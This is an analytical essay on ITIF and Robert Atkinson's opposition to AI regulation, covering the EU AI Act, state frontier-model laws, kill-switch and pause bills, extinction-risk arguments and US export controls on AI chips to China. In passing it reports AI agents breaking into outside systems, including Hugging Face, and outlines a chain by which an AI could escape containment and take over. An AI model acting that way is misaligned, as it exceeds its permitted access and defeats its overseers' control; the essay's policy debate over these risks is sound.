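The record of false alarms is a good reason not to restrict every technology that somebody warns about, but it does little to dismiss a warning about extinction. In the second invented case, waiting was the better choice even though the system had a 999 in 1,000 chance of being harmless. The asbestos example is less convincing than it looks, because the cancers take decades to develop. By the time the harm was plain, it was too late for people who had already breathed the dust.

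### Europe, the states and Congress

Atkinson restated his advice in February 2026, in an article for The Ripon Forum (2026), a Republican policy magazine. Above all, he wrote, policymakers "should do no harm", which meant resisting those he called Luddites, who would hold AI back with taxes and rules borrowed from a "failed EU playbook". ITIF's summary of the article lists this as the first of five recommendations. The other four are that Congress should improve training and help for workers who have to change jobs, speed up construction of data centres and their power supply, open up data in fields such as health and education, and stand up to foreign governments that target American AI companies.

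None of the five is about safety, though he had asked for research on it in 2016. He also lists fourteen complaints about AI that he considers incorrect, from bias to electricity prices, but doesn't include extinction or loss of control. The article is mainly about whether AI is a financial bubble, so he may have thought the subject didn't belong there.

Atkinson's recommendation on data is hard to reconcile with his 2016 advice not to worry about privacy because existing laws protected it. He now wants to reform "restrictive data privacy laws" so that organisations can collect and share more data. The data might well be useful, but people can't rely on existing laws for protection if Congress loosens them without putting something else in their place.

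In April Atkinson (2026) told a roundtable of two House Oversight subcommittees that if AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, the American economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045 than currently projected. The arithmetic is right, since 1 percent compounded over twenty years comes to 22 percent. If the same improvement began a year later, the economy of 2045 would be about 1 percent smaller. That is a great deal of money, but it would not be absurd to give it up for a year's work on a system that might do irreparable harm. Atkinson, however, fears a lasting national habit of caution rather than a one-year delay. He argued in *The EU’s innovation policy only fools itself* that Europe's many programmes to support new companies could not succeed without a culture and regulations that embrace disruption.

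ITIF's *Europe’s Innovation Lethargy Should Be a Lesson of What Not to Do* (2025) objects to the EU AI Act's strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including facial recognition and health technologies, and argues that small start-ups can hardly cope with them. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025) asks the Commission to replace the precautionary principle with the innovation principle throughout its policymaking, and suggests writing the innovation principle into an EU treaty. The EU already has an innovation principle, but officials don't have to consider it, and ITIF complains that the European Parliament has little awareness of it.

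ITIF's evidence that caution has made Europe poorer is weak. ITIF compares the EU economy, which grew from $16.4 trillion in 2008 to $18.6 trillion in 2023, with the American one, which nearly doubled. The AI Act dates from 2024, so it can't explain this gap, part of which comes from the euro's fall against the dollar.

The objection to the rules on health tools is better, because many of those tools resemble the tumour program. But the Act also has rules for a different danger. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. This duty doesn't keep a product off the market until someone proves it safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* treats a lack of evidence as a reason to pass rules that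 produce some. A supporter of the innovation principle ought to welcome such rules, because governments can't address risks when they arise unless they know about them.

In the United States, ITIF wants federal law to override, or preempt, state rules. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Two weeks later ITIF was still urging Congress to "maintain" the moratorium and to preempt state digital rules much more broadly. Atkinson himself criticises American regulation more generally. In September 2026 he called for replacing the country's approach to regulation, arguing that incremental reform would not be enough. In an article the next month he blamed "conflicting rulebooks", among other things, for America's loss of ground to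 China, according to ITIF's summary. Conflicting state laws do impose costs on companies, but this supports preemption rather than less precaution, since a single federal law could be stricter than any of them.

### ITIF's response to the incidents and bills of 2026

By August 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on the most capable AI models. Michelle Lopes Maldonado compared them in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California's law covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than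 the most advanced ones.

Maldonado objects that the number of operations is a poor guide to danger. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used that figure in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models to exceed it by 2030. Better methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computing, so a risky model could fall below the threshold. She wants a federal centre to write a definition based on what models can do, and to keep updating it. One advantage of the present method is that developers can estimate the operations before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities can be tested.

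She accepts that a small number of models "warrant exceptional regulation", and her argument is about which models those should be. She counts it as a failure if a dangerous one escapes that regulation. Atkinson wrote in 2016 that AI systems were no different from shovels or tractors, which implies that even the most capable models need no exceptional rules.

After AI agents broke into outside systems that summer, politicians proposed letting the government order AI systems shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced one bill in July, and another, from Senator John Kennedy, failed on the Senate floor in September. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem*, David Kertai opposed a mandatory kill switch. He argued that hackers would try to seize it and that it might not work on open-weight models, which run on computers the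 developer doesn't control. Officials would also have to know which system to stop, but OpenAI took four days to publicly link its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Kertai prefers controls such as revoking an agent's credentials or cutting off its network access.

Kertai still grants that an emergency shutdown "could be useful" if it would stop the threat. His objections are good reasons not to depend on a shutdown switch, but they count less strongly against having one. His point about open-weight models even favours precaution, because a model that nobody can recall after release has to be checked beforehand.

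ITIF opposes pauses most firmly. In September it condemned a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, arguing in part that a ban would not eliminate "the underlying risks" (ITIF press release). In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro, by then ITIF's president, argued that Hubinger's 10 percent has no empirical basis, because no AI has ever tried to exterminate humanity and so there is no record from which to calculate a probability. He also argued that extinction would require a long chain of events, in which an AI became vastly more capable, acquired goals that conflict with ours, gained autonomy and resources, escaped detection or containment, and overcame any remaining physical and institutional obstacles.

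Castro is right that nobody can measure the probability, but that doesn't make it small, and neither does the fact that it depends on a chain of five steps. If each step had a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened (another invented number), the whole chain would have a chance of about 8 percent, not far from the figure he rejects. He compares the fear to the worry that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists could answer that worry because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, but nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people.

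Castro's advice goes further than Atkinson's general call for safety research in 2016. He writes that potentially catastrophic risks justify research "precisely because uncertainty remains", and that governments and companies can test models for dangerous capabilities, improve containment, develop monitoring and study alignment, or how to get AI to do what people intend. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in November, Castro opposed development pauses and moratoriums on data centres, but backed more federal spending on AI safety research and support for the government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Testing for dangerous capabilities is hard to reconcile with a strict innovation principle. A test protects the public only if someone holds back a model that fails it, and a law requiring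 that would be precautionary because it would act before any harm had happened.

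## Atkinson on AI and chip competition with China

Atkinson thinks the existential threat to the United States comes from China's industrial policy. "America faces an existential challenge from China's systematic campaign" to dominate advanced industries, he said in ITIF's *US "National Power Industries" Are in Deep Jeopardy* (2025). By "existential" he means that the country could lose its wealth and power, not that its people could die out.

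Atkinson (2024) told a House committee that the Obama administration had made him co-chair of a group of experts on American and Chinese innovation. In a January 2025 essay for The New York Times, which ITIF (2025) summarised, he wrote that the United States was already in an industrial war. He called China a "power trader", a country that accepts losses in order to weaken its rivals.

### His assessment of China

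In *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, Atkinson (2024) compared Chinese firms with the world's leaders in ten industries. He and his colleagues read the literature, talked to experts and scored 44 randomly chosen companies on how original their work was. Their ratings of each industry are judgements based on this evidence. They placed China near the lead in AI and gaining rapidly, but lagging in semiconductors and making only modest progress there, partly because of export controls on chipmaking equipment.

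At that time Atkinson expected China to be at or close to the frontier in most advanced industries within 10 to 20 years. Seventeen months later, in ITIF's *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War* (2026), he wrote that it was too late to stop China from drawing level in most of them, and he named AI and semiconductors among them. He thought America "still will likely lose" even if Washington acted boldly. He now aims to keep Western industries alive. In AFPC-USA's *Why China's Industrial Strategy Is Reshaping Global Competition*, an interview he gave after stepping down as ITIF's president, he urged the West to act within three or four years and listed memory chips among the products it could lose.

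Atkinson calls the sectors he worries about "national power industries". Some make weapons, some make goods that both armies and consumers use, such as chips and displays, and others supply the parts and skills those producers need. A country that loses these industries has to buy from its rival, and the rival can stop selling. Atkinson says this has already happened in a small way. By his account, President Trump threatened to withhold jet engines from a Chinese aircraft maker, then backed down when Beijing threatened to withhold rare earth minerals.

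He also thinks that losing sales leads to further losses. In an example from the full study (ITIF 2024), a company spends $400,000 on research, design and machinery before it makes anything, then $10,000 on each unit, which it sells for about $14,500. If it sells 100 units, it earns $50,000. If a subsidised competitor takes a quarter of those sales, the company loses $62,500, cuts its research, and has a worse product to sell next time. (ITIF gives the price as $14,450, but its results only work with $14,500.) The example fits chipmaking fairly well, because the first chip of a new design costs a great deal and the next one very little.

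Atkinson adds that China's gains must be the West's losses, because the market for advanced goods is largely fixed. His evidence is that ten advanced industries made up 11.9 percent of world output in 1995 and 11.8 percent in 2020. But a steady share of a growing economy is a growing market, so Chinese and Western firms can both sell more than before. Atkinson makes a similar argument himself when he tells people who worry about jobs that the amount of work isn't fixed. The objection is weaker against his worry about power, since power depends on how a country compares with its rivals.

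### How export controls can backfire

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to slow China's progress in AI, especially for military uses.

The argument that these controls backfire follows from the example of the company with high fixed costs. American chipmakers lose Chinese customers and so have less money for research. Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, according to Lawfare. The lost customers turn to Chinese suppliers, which would have struggled to win them while Nvidia's chips were available. Those suppliers spend the income on better chips and eventually compete with American firms in other countries too.

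Atkinson accepts most of this. In ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), he and three colleagues write that the government should keep export controls as an option but use them with restraint. They say the Commerce Department should block a sale only if it is certain that China can't get similar technology at home or from another country. They also want Washington to investigate smuggling more actively and to set up a modern version of COCOM, the committee through which Western allies limited sales to the Soviet Union.

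Their main evidence is Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, which the United States cut off from many American suppliers in 2019. Huawei's share of the world market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024, while American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to it between 2021 and 2024. Huawei says it replaced over 13,000 components, and its own operating system now has nearly a billion users.

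The lost sales are a real cost, and the controls clearly failed to destroy Huawei. But its 31 percent market share doesn't show what its share would have been without the controls. By ITIF's own account, Huawei had been preparing since 2012, so it is hard to know how much of its progress the controls caused. Telephone networks can also run on older chips than those needed to train large AI models.

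In his 2024 study, however, Atkinson found China's rate of progress striking in every field except semiconductors and quantum computing, and he attributed the semiconductor exception partly to export controls on equipment. Those controls would probably pass his test. He told AFPC-USA that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has an enormous lead that China may find far harder to close than other leads. So even someone who accepts his test and his evidence should want tight controls on the machines.

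His colleagues have applied the backfire argument to particular Nvidia chips. In *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Castro welcomed the decision to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which it had designed to comply with the controls. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supported sales of the more powerful H200, partly because developers used to Nvidia's software would be slow to leave it, but opposed the government's plan to take a 25 percent fee. As ITIF's president, Castro continued to argue against tighter controls in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). Nvidia is one of ITIF's donors, but others outside ITIF make the same case, as in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025).

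Another colleague of Atkinson's, Long (2025), estimated in *Decoupling Risks* that completely ending semiconductor trade with China would cost American firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion, while South Korean firms would gain $21 billion and those of Europe, Taiwan and Japan $12 billion to $15 billion each. The Chinese share would presumably grow as China built more factories, but in the short run these estimates support Atkinson's call for allies to act together better than they support the fear of handing the market to Chinese firms.

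The argument also depends on Beijing letting its companies buy American chips. Washington cleared sales of the H20 in August 2025, and in September the Chinese government told its firms not to buy Nvidia's products. ITIF infers that the American ban had been giving China what it wanted. If that is right, lifting the ban won't bring the customers back. Washington lifted its outright ban on the H200 in January 2026, but months later, according to The Washington Times, the Commerce Secretary testified that no sales were final and that China's own policy was an impediment.

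It is also unclear whether Nvidia needs these customers to pay for its research. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts worry that making H200s for China would use up manufacturing capacity that could have supplied American buyers. According to Brookings, four American technology companies alone planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. When demand exceeds supply, a firm that loses one customer can sell to another, so the spiral in ITIF's example doesn't start.

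### How much computing power China has

The case for export controls is that computing power limits what an AI laboratory can do. Training a large model takes so many calculations that a laboratory with fewer or slower chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or wait longer. It also needs chips to serve its users. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes the controls as a "speed bump" rather than a wall, and notes that the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek called them his company's biggest constraint. If China will eventually catch up, as Atkinson believes, controls can only delay it, but a delay of a few years could still be valuable.

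A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing called the H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China. CNAS (2026) estimated that a January 2026 rule could let China buy chips with the combined power of nearly 900,000 H200s.

ITIF replied that China doesn't need the H200, because it already has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing power, compared with 44 percent for the United States. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system uses 384 chips to compete with an Nvidia system that uses 72, and China has plenty of electricity to run the extra chips.

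Other evidence suggests that ITIF was too relaxed about this. The speaker at the CFR briefing also said that China didn't plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for another two years. ITIF wrote that China had a surplus of computing power, but according to Brookings, Chinese AI laboratories are short of it, partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Linking more chips together is a good way to make up for weak ones, but it doesn't help a laboratory that can't get enough chips.

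Huawei's plans for 2026 are better evidence for Atkinson's side. According to ITIF, the company meant to release a system that joins 8,192 chips and has 6.7 times the processing power of the one Nvidia planned for the same year. But each system needs so many chips that its importance depends on how many Huawei can make.

In his June 2026 article, Castro mentions a report of hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies tried to get advanced Nvidia chips despite the controls. Smuggling makes controls less effective, and Atkinson was right to ask for more enforcement. But these buyers evidently either don't think Huawei's chips are as good as Nvidia's or can't get enough of Huawei's. On this evidence, controls on the best AI chips come close to passing Atkinson's test too, though they may never give officials the certainty he demands.

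### Industrial policy without regulation

Atkinson wants to compete with China mainly through government spending. In 2024 he asked Congress to triple the main tax credit for research to 42 percent, give a 25 percent credit for new machinery, and set up a development bank and five industrial research institutes. He calls this approach "national power capitalism", in which the state sets goals and helps private companies reach them. It goes well beyond the usual pro-business programme, and he is scathing about economists who think governments should leave the choice of industries to markets.

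Atkinson wants the government to subsidise chip factories and leave AI companies alone. These positions are consistent because he judges both policies by whether they strengthen American industry. He complained to AFPC-USA, for instance, that clean-air permits had delayed the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's factories in Arizona, which the country badly needs.

The difficulty is how much Atkinson trusts officials to predict which technologies will matter in ten years, as they must to pick the right industries. He admits that Washington's capacity for this work is "extremely thin", and he retells a Chinese official's regret that China invested in video recorders just as DVDs arrived. The official's lesson was to "make better bets", and Atkinson seems to agree. He could reply, often correctly, that a bad subsidy only wastes money while a bad rule stops other people's work. But he is far more patient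 with officials who guess wrong about industries than with those who guess wrong about dangers.

Atkinson's case for acting against China is itself precautionary. He can't prove that America will lose its advanced industries, but he argues that the loss would be grave and hard to reverse, that waiting for proof would mean acting too late, and that "bold action is worth the risk". People who worry about extinction from AI reason the same way. Under the innovation principle, by contrast, a government would deal with the loss of an industry if and when it happened.

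### Why he thinks America can't afford to slow down

Atkinson's views on China give him another reason to oppose AI regulation. He lists "rejecting paranoid narratives around AI" among the things America must do to compete, and he told AFPC-USA that a letter from prominent economists calling for stricter AI rules exemplified the anti-technology thinking the West has to reverse. The underlying logic is that if China won't slow down, the United States would give up its lead by holding back, and the dangerous system would still get built, in a country with less interest in American safety.

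This is a serious argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates actually propose would cost American developers perhaps 1 or 2 percent, and that the US starts with about ten times China's computing power. Both numbers are rough, but even a cost five times higher would leave a ninefold lead. Selling China hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would probably narrow the gap more, so someone whose main concern is the lead should worry about chip exports before safety testing.

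One country can also make the world safer by taking more care on its own. Suppose the most advanced American and Chinese systems each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented number). The chance that at least one does is about 4 percent. If American developers halve their own risk, that chance falls to about 3 percent, even if China changes nothing. The benefit disappears only if the delay caused by the extra care lets a more dangerous Chinese system get ahead.

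Racing can also make both systems more dangerous. Suppose a company finds a fault that would take three months to fix. If its rival is a year behind, the company can fix it and stay ahead. If the rival is a month behind, fixing the fault means losing the lead, and the rival faces the same choice. Both may then skip the work and end up in the same relative position with worse systems.

Atkinson's March 2026 report applies the prisoner's dilemma to America's allies. In the dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Similarly, each ally profits from trading with China, while all of them grow weaker. "Only laws, regulations, binding agreements, and patriotism" will stop them, he and his colleagues write. Supporters of a pause mostly want a binding agreement too, covering both China and America.

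Atkinson would presumably answer that Beijing can't be trusted to keep such an agreement. He thinks persuading the Communist Party to change course is a waste of effort, because it is committed to dominating these industries. That is a good reason to doubt a promise to end subsidies, which benefit China. But an AI that escaped control would harm China too, so Beijing has its own reason to want limits, provided each side can check on the other. Mark Beall, who also wants America to beat China commercially and militarily, made this case in testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). He said a race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and that the United States should be open to a narrow deal that it could verify.

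Atkinson does not seem to have answered the point about racing directly. His answer is in effect the one he gave in 2016, that nobody would build such machines unless they were largely safe. If that is right, racing does not reduce safety, and America should move as fast as it can. But competition with China gives doubters no reason to change their minds, because a company with a rival close behind has a reason to build the machine before it knows whether it is safe.
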